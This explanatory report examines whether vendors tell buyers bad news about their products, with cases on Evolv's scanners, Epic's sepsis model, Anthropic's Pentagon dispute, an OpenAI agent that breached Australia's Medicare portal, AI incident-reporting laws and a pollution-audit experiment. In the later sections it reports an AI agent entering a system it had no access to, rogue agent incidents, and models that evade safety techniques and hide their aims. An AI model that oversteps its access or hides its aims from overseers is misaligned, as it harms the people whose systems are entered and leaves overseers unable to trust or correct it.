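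Schools could have tested Express themselves in a few minutes. If it catches 58 percent of knives and each pass is independent of the last, an official who carried a knife through five times would have had about a 93 percent chance of seeing it miss at least once (1 − 0.58⁵). Evolv says it encouraged customers to test independently, according to *Evolv announces resolution of FTC inquiry*, a report on the trade site SecurityInfoWatch. It is fair to criticize districts that spent millions without testing, but Evolv had also given them what looked like an independent test.

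Anyone who searched could have read the longer report by late 2022. According to NBC Chicago, Ohio's largest school district still signed a $3 million contract in early 2023, two months before a stabbing at a Columbus high school.

### Schools' contracts and the right to cancel

Evolv usually leased its scanners on four-year subscriptions, according to company disclosures to investors listed in Quiver Quantitative's *Risk Factors Dashboard*. Holyoak (2024) notes in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* that the schools' contracts gave them no right to cancel. If a school left early, Evolv could collect the fees for the whole remaining term. NBC Chicago reports that the district in Utica, New York, canceled after a stabbing in 2022, so schools could sometimes get out, but they could not count on it.

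KSL's *FTC settles with weapons detector company used in Utah schools* reports that one Utah district paid $280,000 to lease scanners for four years and $250,000 a year for guards to run them. Over the four years, the guards would account for nearly 80 percent of the total cost, so a promise to cut labor costs mattered a great deal. The district was still pleased with the scanners and credited them with a fall in weapons on campus.

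A federal magistrate judge signed the settlement on December 5, 2024. Under the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), Evolv had to give schools that signed contracts between April 2022 and June 2023 a 60-day window to cancel without owing future fees. The order excluded schools that had first run a pilot of at least 30 days, had bought 15 or more scanners, or had added scanners more than 45 days after deploying the first. Evolv neither admitted nor denied the allegations and paid no penalty.

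Holyoak supported the complaint but thought the FTC had no authority to rewrite the contracts. Ferguson thought the remedy was lawful but close to the limit of the agency's power. He pointed out that a buyer who was misled into signing a contract may void it, even if the contract has no term allowing it. To use that right, a school district would have had to sue or be sued.

The order allows Evolv to make any claim, including about accuracy, that is not misleading and that the company can support with competent and reliable evidence. Some accounts overstate the restriction. EFF, for example, asks what Evolv has left to sell if it can no longer talk about accuracy. The order does not require Evolv to publish how many knives its scanners miss.

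Evolv (2025) reported that 5 of the 65 eligible school customers canceled, giving up 24 of 237 scanners, while four others added scanners. This may partly reflect satisfaction, as Evolv suggests, but contracts continued unless schools acted, and schools that canceled had to find another way to screen their students.

Evolv has kept growing. It had more than 1,200 customers in March 2026, and SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv Expands Weapons Detection Footprint as Customers Embrace Broader Security Platform* (2026) reports that it added 70 in the second quarter. Evolv's *Press Contacts* page gives third-quarter revenue of $47.3 million, up 10 percent from a year earlier, though the company lost $15.6 million. The knives that Evolv's scanners missed in 2021 and 2022 are weak evidence of how well its current scanners work, because the company has since changed the settings and the hardware.

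### Epic's sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection, and patients do better if doctors treat it early. Epic's model calculated a risk score from a patient's record every 15 minutes, and a hospital could set it to alert staff when the score passed a chosen threshold. Epic built the first version from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems.

The usual measure of such a model is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model would have an AUC of 1. Epic's own figures for hospitals ranged from 0.76 to 0.83.

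*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles, Donnelly and colleagues, 2021) reported an area under the ROC curve of 0.63 for Epic's model. The study used the records of 27,697 adults who had 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital in 2018 and 2019. Sepsis developed in 2,552 of the stays, and the model missed 1,709 of these, or 67 percent, at a threshold within Epic's recommended range. It flagged 6,971 stays in total, about one in eight of which involved sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals were using the model by then.

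Epic replied that the researchers had tested the model hypothetically and skipped the tuning that hospitals are supposed to do before using it. It also said that customers could see the formula, the inputs and the accuracy figures. The first objection has some force, because a hospital can adjust the threshold to trade missed cases against false alarms. But adjusting the threshold does not change the AUC, which covers all thresholds, so it cannot explain the gap between 0.63 and 0.76.

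Timing explains more of the gap. Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the onset of sepsis. When they also counted scores from up to three hours afterward, the AUC rose to 0.80, within Epic's range. By then doctors have often begun ordering tests and antibiotics, and a model can use those orders as clues. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran et al., 2024) found the same pattern in 77,582 Michigan hospital stays. The AUC was 0.87 using predictions from the whole stay, 0.62 using only those made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.53 using only those made before a doctor ordered a blood culture. A model that detects sepsis at about the same time as the doctor can have a high AUC and still be of little use as a warning.

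There is, however, evidence that Epic's warnings help. In a randomized trial in a Cleveland emergency department, patients whose clinicians saw the alerts received antibiotics sooner (Tarabichi et al., 2022). A trial in one emergency department doesn't show that the alerts help at hundreds of hospitals, but it is a reason not to call the model worthless.

In October 2022 the health news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model. Epic adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins, relied less on doctors' antibiotic orders, and recommended that hospitals train the model on their own patients' data before using it. These changes closely address the main criticisms, which suggests that Epic took them seriously, whatever it said in public. The 67 percent figure describes the first version, though people still quote it as if it applied to the current one.

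### Many buyers instead of one

The evidence against Evolv fits sales exaggeration, and something worse if the company helped remove bad results from a report it called independent. The FTC's allegation is roughly that Evolv had worse results and concealed them. The evidence against Epic fits an honest disagreement over measurement, though Epic had a commercial reason to prefer the measure that made its model look better. Nobody has produced a document showing that Epic concealed a worse figure.

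Neither case is good evidence that the vendor feared losing a particular customer. A school in the second year of a four-year contract could withdraw little business from Evolv until the contract came up for renewal. Evolv made its boldest claims in marketing, whose audience was largely schools that had not yet signed. Hospitals that keep their records in Epic's software would find leaving slow and expensive, and are unlikely to leave over one feature.

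A dependent supplier worries about how one buyer will react to bad news. A vendor with a thousand buyers can lose any one of them without much harm, but it may worry that the rest will hear about one buyer's bad experience. Boeing had a similar concern when it talked an airline out of simulator training. In late 2026, Evolv had $140.5 million in annual recurring revenue and 1,200 customers, so the average customer supplied less than a tenth of 1 percent of that revenue. If news of missed knives drove away one customer in twenty, Evolv would lose about $7 million a year. In the payoff model, *V* is then the value of all the business that the news could affect, not just one renewal.

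Evolv tells investors that its business could suffer if its products fail, "or are perceived to fail", to detect threats. Lawyers put warnings like this in almost every company's filings, so it is weak evidence of what anyone at Evolv was thinking when they wrote an advertisement. Any fear of losing business also seems to have been overdone, since sales still grew after the FTC publicized the missed knives nationally and Evolv had to write to 65 customers that the agency considered some of Evolv's claims misleading.

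There is better evidence that Evolv's staff were eager to book sales. Evolv's *Form 10-Q* (2025) says an investigation by its independent directors found that employees had given some customers terms outside the written contracts and kept those terms from the company's auditors. Some of these deals effectively placed scanners on consignment, yet Evolv had counted the revenue early. Senior finance staff knew of internal allegations in July 2024 but did not take them to the board's audit committee before Evolv filed its results. The chief financial officer resigned, and four other employees left. These findings concern bad news about revenue that was withheld from auditors and directors, so they do not show why Evolv's advertisements left out the knives.

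When a product has many buyers, it also matters whether they share what they learn. A single customer like NASA sees every report its supplier sends. A school that finds a weakness in its scanner may never tell other districts, and may not want it known that students can bring knives in. The vendor can be the only one that hears from every buyer. New York City did publish results from its subway trial, in which EFF counts 118 false alarms and 12 knives in 2,749 scans. Other buyers can use these figures to estimate how often false alarms will occur, but not how many knives the scanners missed.

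### What purchase contracts require vendors to disclose

No general US federal law requires AI vendors to tell buyers their products' error rates, so disclosure usually depends on what the buyer asks for. Evolv's description of its contracts covers payment in detail and promises "when-and-if available threat updates", which doesn't commit the company to a schedule. A standard warranty that a product will perform as documented helps the buyer little if the documentation gives no detection rate.

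The White House budget office's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) tells federal agencies to write contracts that let them keep testing an AI system after they buy it and that require the vendor to give notice before adding new AI features. Such notice would matter for a product like Epic's, where an update can change which patients trigger an alert. The memo does not bind school districts or private hospitals, though they could copy its terms. The European Union's model clauses for public buyers of AI, updated in 2025, go further for high-risk systems by requiring the supplier to document accuracy and known risks, but buyers do not have to use the clauses.

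Hospitals have had stronger protection than schools. Since January 2025, a federal rule has required developers of certified health-record software to show users how they built and tested the predictive models they supply, including any outside validation and known risks. Under this rule, a hospital considering Epic's first sepsis model would have had a right to much of the information that Wong and colleagues had to work out for themselves. In December 2025, the health department proposed dropping these requirements to reduce the burden on developers.

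Even a good disclosure clause usually covers only what the vendor knew on the day of sale. Evolv learned things from the stabbing in New York that a school could not have found in a contract signed six months earlier. A buyer could ask for a clause that requires the vendor to report serious failures at other customers' sites within a fixed time and lets the buyer cancel if it does not. Vendors would object that early reports are often wrong and that other customers' incidents are confidential, but they could leave out names and mark which reports are unconfirmed. The clause would also make it harder for a vendor to settle with one unhappy school while others go on trusting the same setting.

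## AI companies and their government customers

Unlike the schools that leased Evolv's scanners, most customers of general-purpose AI companies can stop paying almost at once, but few provide more than a small part of a company's income. A government can do a company more harm than its spending suggests, because it has powers that other customers lack. In 2026 the US Defense Department used some of these powers against Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, after Anthropic refused to let it use Claude for two purposes.

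### How much one customer is worth

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26 to sell shares to the public, made it possible to measure how much the company depends on its customers. In 2025, two unnamed customers each supplied 12 percent of its revenue, according to *Anthropic招股书，全招了* (程, 2026), a Chinese news report on an earlier copy of the prospectus. That is about $550 million each. Some investors guessed that the customers were Cursor and GitHub Copilot, coding tools that also offer rival companies' models, but this was unconfirmed.

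The concentration has since fallen. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by an investment research firm, gives figures from the amended filing of November 2:

| Period | Revenue | Share from the largest customers |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $4.6 billion | Two customers at 12% each |
| January to September 2026 | $33.2 billion | Five customers at about 25% together, none above 10% |
| July to September 2026 | $17.0 billion | Five customers at about 21% together |

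Anthropic's five largest customers paid an average of about $1.7 billion each in the first nine months of 2026, so losing one would hurt the company. But more than 11,900 customers had each paid at least $100,000 over the previous year. These customers paid an average of about $2.2 million each, less than 0.01 percent of Anthropic's revenue.

About four-fifths of Anthropic's revenue comes from fees that depend on how much customers use Claude. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that many contracts let customers reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. At the end of September, customers had committed to $13.8 billion of future purchases, less than eleven weeks of revenue at the third quarter's pace. A customer paying by usage can in effect decide every day whether to renew, while Thiokol's contract with NASA came up for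 renewal every few years.

Switching is also fairly easy. Many companies already use models from both Anthropic and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Sacra cites a report that Spellbook, which sells software for reviewing contracts, moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic began to compete with it. VentureBeat described business customers in 2025 as adopting new models within weeks of release, whatever the price.

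In the payoff model, easy switching raises *d*, the chance that a warning costs the vendor business, but it can also make the loss smaller and shorter. If a customer that spends $100 million a year responds to a warning by moving a tenth of its work elsewhere for six months, the vendor loses $5 million in revenue. The customer may come back when the vendor fixes the fault or releases a better model. An aerospace supplier that loses a production contract, by contrast, may wait a decade for another chance.

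Anthropic has more reason to worry about news that alarms all its customers at once. It had agreed to spend about $895 billion on computing in the future, with $69.8 billion due in the year after September 2026, and it owes much of this however little its customers buy. It has been encouraging large customers to sign multi-year deals with minimum payments in return for lower prices. Such deals would protect it from a sudden loss after bad news, which might make it easier for the company to be candid. They would also make it harder for a customer to act on the news, as Evolv's leases did.

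In the filing, Anthropic estimated that customers breaking its usage policy or commercial terms supplied 5 to 7 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Honesty about misuse therefore also costs Anthropic money, because it gives up some of that revenue when it looks hard for misuse and acts on it.

Direct sales to the Defense Department were small by comparison. In July 2025 the department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Spread evenly over the two years, the full amount would be $25 million a quarter, about half of 1 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first quarter of 2026. That share excludes sales to civilian agencies and to the defense contractors that build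 Claude into their own products, so it understates how much of Anthropic's revenue the government could affect.

### The dispute over military uses

US defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, meaning the use of weapons that kill without a human decision. These limits existed only in the written terms, since Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude or block a forbidden use. The department did not treat the limits as a danger at first, and while they were in force it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

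In the fall of 2025, Anthropic and the Defense Department discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous killing. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put similar language into every contract for AI services.

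Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged draft wording with Emil Michael, an under secretary, for about three months. On February 24, Amodei met Hegseth, who praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. But Hegseth said the department had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns.

Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it did not, he would label it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department, its contractors and other agencies, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. The court later pointed out that these threats were hard to reconcile, because they implied that Anthropic was both essential and a danger to national security.

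Anthropic publicly refused on February 26. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, but gave agencies that needed time to switch up to six months. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

### A warning about reliability and a refusal on principle

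Anthropic told the department that it objected to the two uses and that Claude was not reliable enough for them. Only the reliability claim is bad news about a product. One way to separate the two is to ask whether Anthropic's position would change if Claude improved.

On autonomous weapons, it probably would. Amodei wrote that Claude could not handle such warfare reliably enough, given how grave a mistake could be, and his public statement referred to the limits of "today's technology". An engineer could raise the same objection to a new missile and withdraw it after enough successful tests.

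Anthropic raised one technical problem with surveillance, that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. But its broader argument was that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and a more capable Claude would increase that concern. Anthropic also said that giving up the limits would "contradict our deeply held values", which is a refusal on principle that doesn't depend on how well the model performs.

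Making the moral and technical arguments at once may have weakened the warning, since an official who hears a moral objection may suspect that the technical one is there to support it. Amodei tried to prevent this in a January 15 email, writing that Anthropic's proposals came from its knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and that it was not second-guessing the department's expertise. The same month, he published an essay calling for firm limits on how democracies use AI. He was entitled to do both, but the department could reasonably wonder which argument mattered more to him.

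The department and the companies that host Claude tested each version without Anthropic's supervision before approving it for operations, so the department did not have to rely on Anthropic's claims about the model. In some ways the department was better placed than Anthropic to learn how the model performed, because Anthropic could not see what officials asked Claude to do.

As far as the four questions go, Anthropic did not withhold bad news. It told its customer what it thought Claude could not do, and repeated this after the customer threatened the company. Thiokol reversed its advice to NASA under much milder pressure, though it had one night to decide, while Anthropic had months.

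Anthropic's stated purpose and its reputation for caution explain its refusal better than the small size of the contract does. That reputation is worth money with other customers and with the researchers it hopes to hire. The contract's size would fit the idea that dependence produces silence, but Hegseth had threatened far more than the contract before Anthropic refused. Suppose that a ban on dealing with defense contractors drove away customers who supplied 5 percent of Anthropic's revenue, a figure invented for illustration. Anthropic would have lost about $237 million a quarter at the time, more than nine times the most it was likely to earn from the agreement.

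### The department's reasons

Michael set out the department's case in a four-page memo on March 2. He wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior in the middle of an operation, and that the model could "drift" as Anthropic introduced new data. He also complained that Anthropic wanted a role in approving operations, that its leaders had questioned the use of Claude in one operation, and that the company had grown hostile in the press.

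The concern about approval had some basis. According to Michael's later written testimony, Anthropic said at a December meeting that officials would have to call the company in real time to request an exception to one of its limits. A commander would be unlikely to accept that during a battle. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which supports the administration's position, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) that a vendor creates operational uncertainty when it keeps control over lawful uses of a product the military relies on.

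The department also has a democratic argument. Congress, the courts and elected officials decide what the military may do, and a company that sells it software has no obvious right to add rules. According to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*, the Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either of the disputed purposes. If so, it was mainly arguing about who decides. Amodei accepted that the department makes military decisions but did not think this obliged Anthropic to sell it every use of Claude.

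The memo's technical claims did not hold up well in court. Anthropic's uncontradicted evidence showed that it cannot reach, alter or shut down a model once the department has installed it, and that the model does not then change by itself. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque. Amodei had told the department before the ban that Anthropic did not object to the operation its leaders had supposedly questioned.

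The department's behavior also made its fear of sabotage hard to believe. On March 4, the day after Hegseth formally declared Anthropic a risk, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### What the government took away and what it still needed

The State Department, the Treasury and several other agencies cut off Claude within days. The National Nuclear Security Administration ordered a halt to work that used it. Hegseth's formal designation excluded Anthropic from purchases for national security systems, and his department's chief information officer told staff to remove the company's products within 180 days.

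Those 180 days give some idea of how much the department depended on its vendor. It had called Claude an unacceptable danger but could not simply switch it off. By mid-June, Fortune (2026) reported, the department had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work to other models and announced that it would "no longer be single-threaded to one AI provider". That was sensible whatever one thinks of the quarrel, because a buyer with several vendors can compare what they tell it and can manage without one that brings bad news. Whether it gets more candor depends on whether it rewards vendors for raising problems or for keeping quiet.

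The government also continued to deal with Anthropic. In April the company briefed officials on Mythos, a new model it was offering for defensive cybersecurity. According to news reports cited by the court, the National Security Agency and NASA soon began to deploy it.

It is unclear how much business Anthropic lost because of the dispute. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), a Reuters story on the prospectus, quotes the company as saying that it may suffer "material revenue losses". Anthropic's revenue still more than doubled, from $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.6 billion in the second, though it might have grown faster without the ban, and some customers may have left quietly.

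The government can also hurt a vendor without being its customer. In June the Commerce Department restricted exports of two of Anthropic's models, and Anthropic disabled them for everyone to comply. The department later lifted the restrictions. Business Standard does not connect the restrictions to the military dispute, but they show why a vendor might want to stay on good terms even with a government that buys little from it.

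### The vendors that raised no objection

OpenAI announced an agreement with the department within hours of the break with Anthropic. In a memo to his staff, Amodei wrote that the "safety layer" described by OpenAI and the department was "safety theater", and he accused both of lying about it. He was writing as a competitor on the day his company lost the customer, so the memo is poor evidence about OpenAI's safeguards. A vendor that accepts all lawful uses may still warn the buyer about errors, and may prefer technical safeguards to contractual limits.

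Hegseth's remark that other vendors had never raised Anthropic's concerns reveals more about incentives. Those vendors may have thought their models reliable enough, may not have tested them for such uses, or may have had doubts and kept them private. The remark doesn't show which explanation is right, but Anthropic learned from it that its competitors' silence counted in their favor. NASA's plan for a second source put similar pressure on Thiokol, although nobody at NASA is known to have praised a rival for raising fewer problems.

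The government's actions against Anthropic could also discourage other companies from speaking up. The District Court for the Northern District of California found that those actions had chilled speech. That finding is about speech in general. Showing that a rival had withheld a technical warning because of the government's actions would require the rival's internal messages.

### Where the litigation stands

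The government designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, as Anthropic (2026) explained in a brief. The company therefore had to challenge the designation in two courts, which have disagreed.

On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for criticizing official views, had denied it a chance to respond beforehand, and had misused a law meant for adversaries who might sabotage military systems. Lin stressed that the department was free to choose another vendor, but she objected to the much wider punishment.

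The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., heard the challenge under the other law, a 2018 statute on the security of government purchases. In April it refused to suspend the designation during the case, and MeriTalk quotes it as saying that Anthropic risked "relatively contained" financial harm to one company. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that at a hearing in May, two of the three judges suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's distrust of the vendor could justify excluding it.

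Those judges formed the majority when the court upheld the designation on September 25, with the third judge dissenting. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes their opinion that the department had "ample support" for finding a risk to national security.

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The company argued that the ruling gives officials "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* (2026) that it would probably grant the request. For now the designation under the 2018 law stands.

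If the ruling survives, vendors may conclude that telling the military their models behave unpredictably could become a reason to exclude them. Every company that sells such models has the same problem, which ought to make admitting it less risky, but a company that openly admits it is easier to single out.

### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks with little supervision, breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. Information Age reports in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026) that the government was not told until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

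Whoever ran the portal needed the news because the Australian government was the injured party, and the delay would matter just as much if none of its agencies had ever bought anything from OpenAI. This makes the case different from Thiokol's and Boeing's, where the party that needed the news was a buyer.

Three months is a long time to wait for news of a break-in, but the delay alone does not show that OpenAI concealed it. A company may take weeks to notice what one of its agents has done, and longer to work out whose system the agent entered. It may also know early and say nothing. The date when OpenAI's staff understood what had happened therefore matters more than the date of the breach.

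Even if OpenAI knew early, fear of losing Australian business would be only one possible motive. A company in that position might worry more about lawsuits, regulators, or customers elsewhere who were deciding whether to trust its agents with their systems. A break-in with minor effects may also be less likely to be discovered than an aircraft accident, because it leaves no wreckage and the victim may never look for it.

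### What vendors publish about themselves

OpenAI has also volunteered a good deal of bad news. By October 16, 2026, it had published 19 cases of its own agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). This number alone doesn't show whether OpenAI's agents are worse than other companies', because companies may differ in how hard they look for misbehavior, what they count as a case, and how candidly they report it.

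Most of the 19 cases dated from May or June, so some could have taken up to five months to appear. Some delay is reasonable, because a company has to establish what happened, and describing a weakness before repairing it can help attackers. But customers may have kept giving similar agents access to their files and accounts during those months. Many AI customers can reduce their use immediately, so early notice would be more useful to them than it was to schools locked into four-year leases, but it would also cost the vendor more.

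Publishing an incident report does not ensure that the right person reads it. A hospital's technology manager may not follow OpenAI's website, and may not be able to tell from a general description whether the hospital's version and settings are affected. A short message to every customer using the same configuration would probably help more than a detailed public report months later. Neither would necessarily reach an outsider like the operator of the Medicare portal.

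Companies also tell investors bad news. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that about 94 of the roughly 300 pages in Anthropic's filing describe risks. Anthropic warns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It also says that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their aims, and that this may reduce its ability to measure how well they are aligned.

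Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading by a writer who follows the industry, argues that the same filing plays the danger down. He says Anthropic mentions the threat to humanity briefly and treats misbehaving models as an ordinary business problem because it wants to sound like a normal company. Both readings are fair. Anthropic did disclose the danger, but it may have softened the wording to be milder than what its staff believe. A prospectus is poor evidence of this, as with Evolv's filings, but the remark about hidden aims deserves more weight because it is more specific than the usual legal warnings.

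Investors want to know whether misbehaving models could hurt the company, but a customer wants to know whether the version it is using this week has started to ignore instructions, which it can't learn from a prospectus.

### What the law requires vendors to report

Two laws now require the largest AI developers to report some incidents. The European Union's AI Act covers general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk", in practice the most capable ones. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power.

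| | EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | California's law |
|---|---|---|
| What developers must report | Serious incidents and possible remedies | Critical safety incidents |
| Deadline | Without undue delay | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury |
| Who receives the report | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or for imminent danger an authority such as the police |

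The EU's code of practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the act, gives more exact deadlines for a first report. A developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death, counted from when it learns that its model was involved. Both OpenAI and Anthropic signed the code. A separate part of the act requires providers of "high-risk" systems, such as some used in hiring or policing, to report serious incidents to the authorities of the country where they happened, normally within 15 days.

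Both laws set a fairly high threshold for reporting. Under the AI Act, a serious incident is one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. California's list includes a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A break-in with minor effects, like the one at Medicare, might not meet either definition. Even if it did, the reports would go to EU or Californian authorities, with no guarantee that anyone would tell the Australian government.

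The European Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with Anthropic's 2025 revenue, 3 percent would be about $138 million. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and Anthropic took in that much about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. In the payoff model, a fine for failing to report adds to the supplier's loss if someone discovers its silence. The European fine could change a selfish company's decision, but the Californian one probably wouldn't unless the publicity does more harm than the fine.

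Customers get much less information under these laws than regulators do. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to give businesses that build on them up-to-date documentation of what the models can and cannot do. This could reveal a known weakness, but it is not an incident notice. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services is to publish only anonymous, combined information about them each year, starting in 2027. Confidentiality may encourage developers to report more frankly, since reports that customers can't see won't reduce sales. But it also allows a regulator to know of a serious failure without the developer's customers finding out.

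A large customer can ask for direct notice in its contract, as a school could have done with Evolv. But when somebody else's agent breaks into an organization's system, that organization has no contract with the vendor. Data-breach laws often don't fill that gap, because they usually require whoever held the data to give notice, and that organization may not know about the break-in.

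## Auditors and AI evaluators who depend on those they check

Customers and regulators who doubt a company's account of its own product can turn to an outside auditor. But the company usually chooses and pays the auditor, which gives the auditor much the same conflict of interest as the Boeing employees who certified parts of the 737 MAX for the FAA. In the Indian state of Gujarat, economists changed how some pollution auditors were chosen and paid, left the arrangement unchanged for others, and checked the auditors' reports against independent measurements.

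### The experiment in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat has required many of its dirtiest factories to submit a yearly pollution audit. The plant hires a private firm, whose staff visit three times a year, measure pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and send a report to the plant and the state regulator. The rules looked strict because the regulator could disqualify an auditor for false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant more than three years running.

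Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, talked to regulators, auditors and plants and found that nobody trusted the audit reports. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480 at the time) for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements they reported.

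The economists worked with the regulator on 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. By lottery, 233 plants entered a reformed system for 2009 and 2010, and 240 stayed in the normal one. The reform had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
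- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-check a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the re-checks. The more accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-checked plants in the normal system, without warning the auditors. The study's estimates imply these shares of pollution readings above the legal limit:

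| | Auditors reported | Re-checks found | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal system | 15.5% | 44.3% | 28.8 points |
| Reformed system | 33.1% | 38.5% | 5.4 points |

Under the normal system, then, auditors reported about a third as many violations as the re-checks found. The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. (These are shares of readings, not of plants, which the study's own summary runs together.)

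The false readings tended to fall just below the limit. For soot and dust from boiler chimneys, auditors in the normal system reported 73 percent of plants between three-quarters of the limit and the limit. Re-checks found only 19 percent of plants in that range and 59 percent above the limit. A reading just inside the limit spares the plant a penalty, and an auditor can write one down without measuring anything.

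Cleaner running on audit days probably explains little of the gap between the auditors' readings and the colleges' re-checks. Plants knew when the auditor was coming but not when the colleges were, so they may have run their filters harder for the audit. But plants in the reformed system also knew their audit dates, and their auditors' readings came much closer to the re-checks. The reform didn't end false reporting. Its auditors still put 39 percent of soot readings just inside the limit, while the re-checks found 14 percent there.

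The plants also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, Duflo and colleagues surveyed both groups and found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed system. For one common measure of organic waste in water, that would be a fall of about 43 milligrams per liter. The average for that measure was 191, and the limit was 30. Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution, and most of it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit barely changed. A few extremely dirty plants in the normal system increase the estimated difference, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers cap the most extreme readings.

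The dirtiest plants risked the most from an honest report. The regulator threatened to close plants or cut off their power in over 70 percent of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10 percent of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit.

### What the experiment can and cannot separate

An accident inquiry works backward from one failure. The Rogers Commission could establish that Thiokol reversed its advice after NASA objected, but not what Thiokol would have said if its next contract had already been signed. In Gujarat, a lottery decided which plants entered the reform and which stayed in the normal system, so the audits in the normal system show what auditors would have reported without the reform. The researchers also did not have to rely on memos and recollections, because the colleges measured the same pollutants at the same points in the plant,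 typically about ten days after the auditor.

Some audit firms, including 15 of the 34 in the second year, did some audits for plants that had hired them and others assigned by the researchers. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when assigned by the researchers than when hired by a plant. So attracting honest auditors cannot explain the reform's whole effect.

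The evidence has weaknesses too. When Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's readings with the re-checks, the difference between the two systems was in the same direction but could have been due to chance. According to a footnote, they also chose many of the re-checked plants in the normal system to cover firms working in both systems, not at random. These problems make the gaps in the table a little less reliable than the lottery suggests. But the comparison of what auditors reported does not depend on the re-checks, and it covers every audit filed in both years.

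The larger difficulty is that the four parts of the reform were introduced together, and the sample was too small to test each one separately. In the payoff model, random assignment and the common pool removed most of what an auditor could lose by reporting honestly. The re-checks raised the chance of exposing a false reading, and the bonus meant that an auditor could lose up to 17,500 rupees for inaccuracy.

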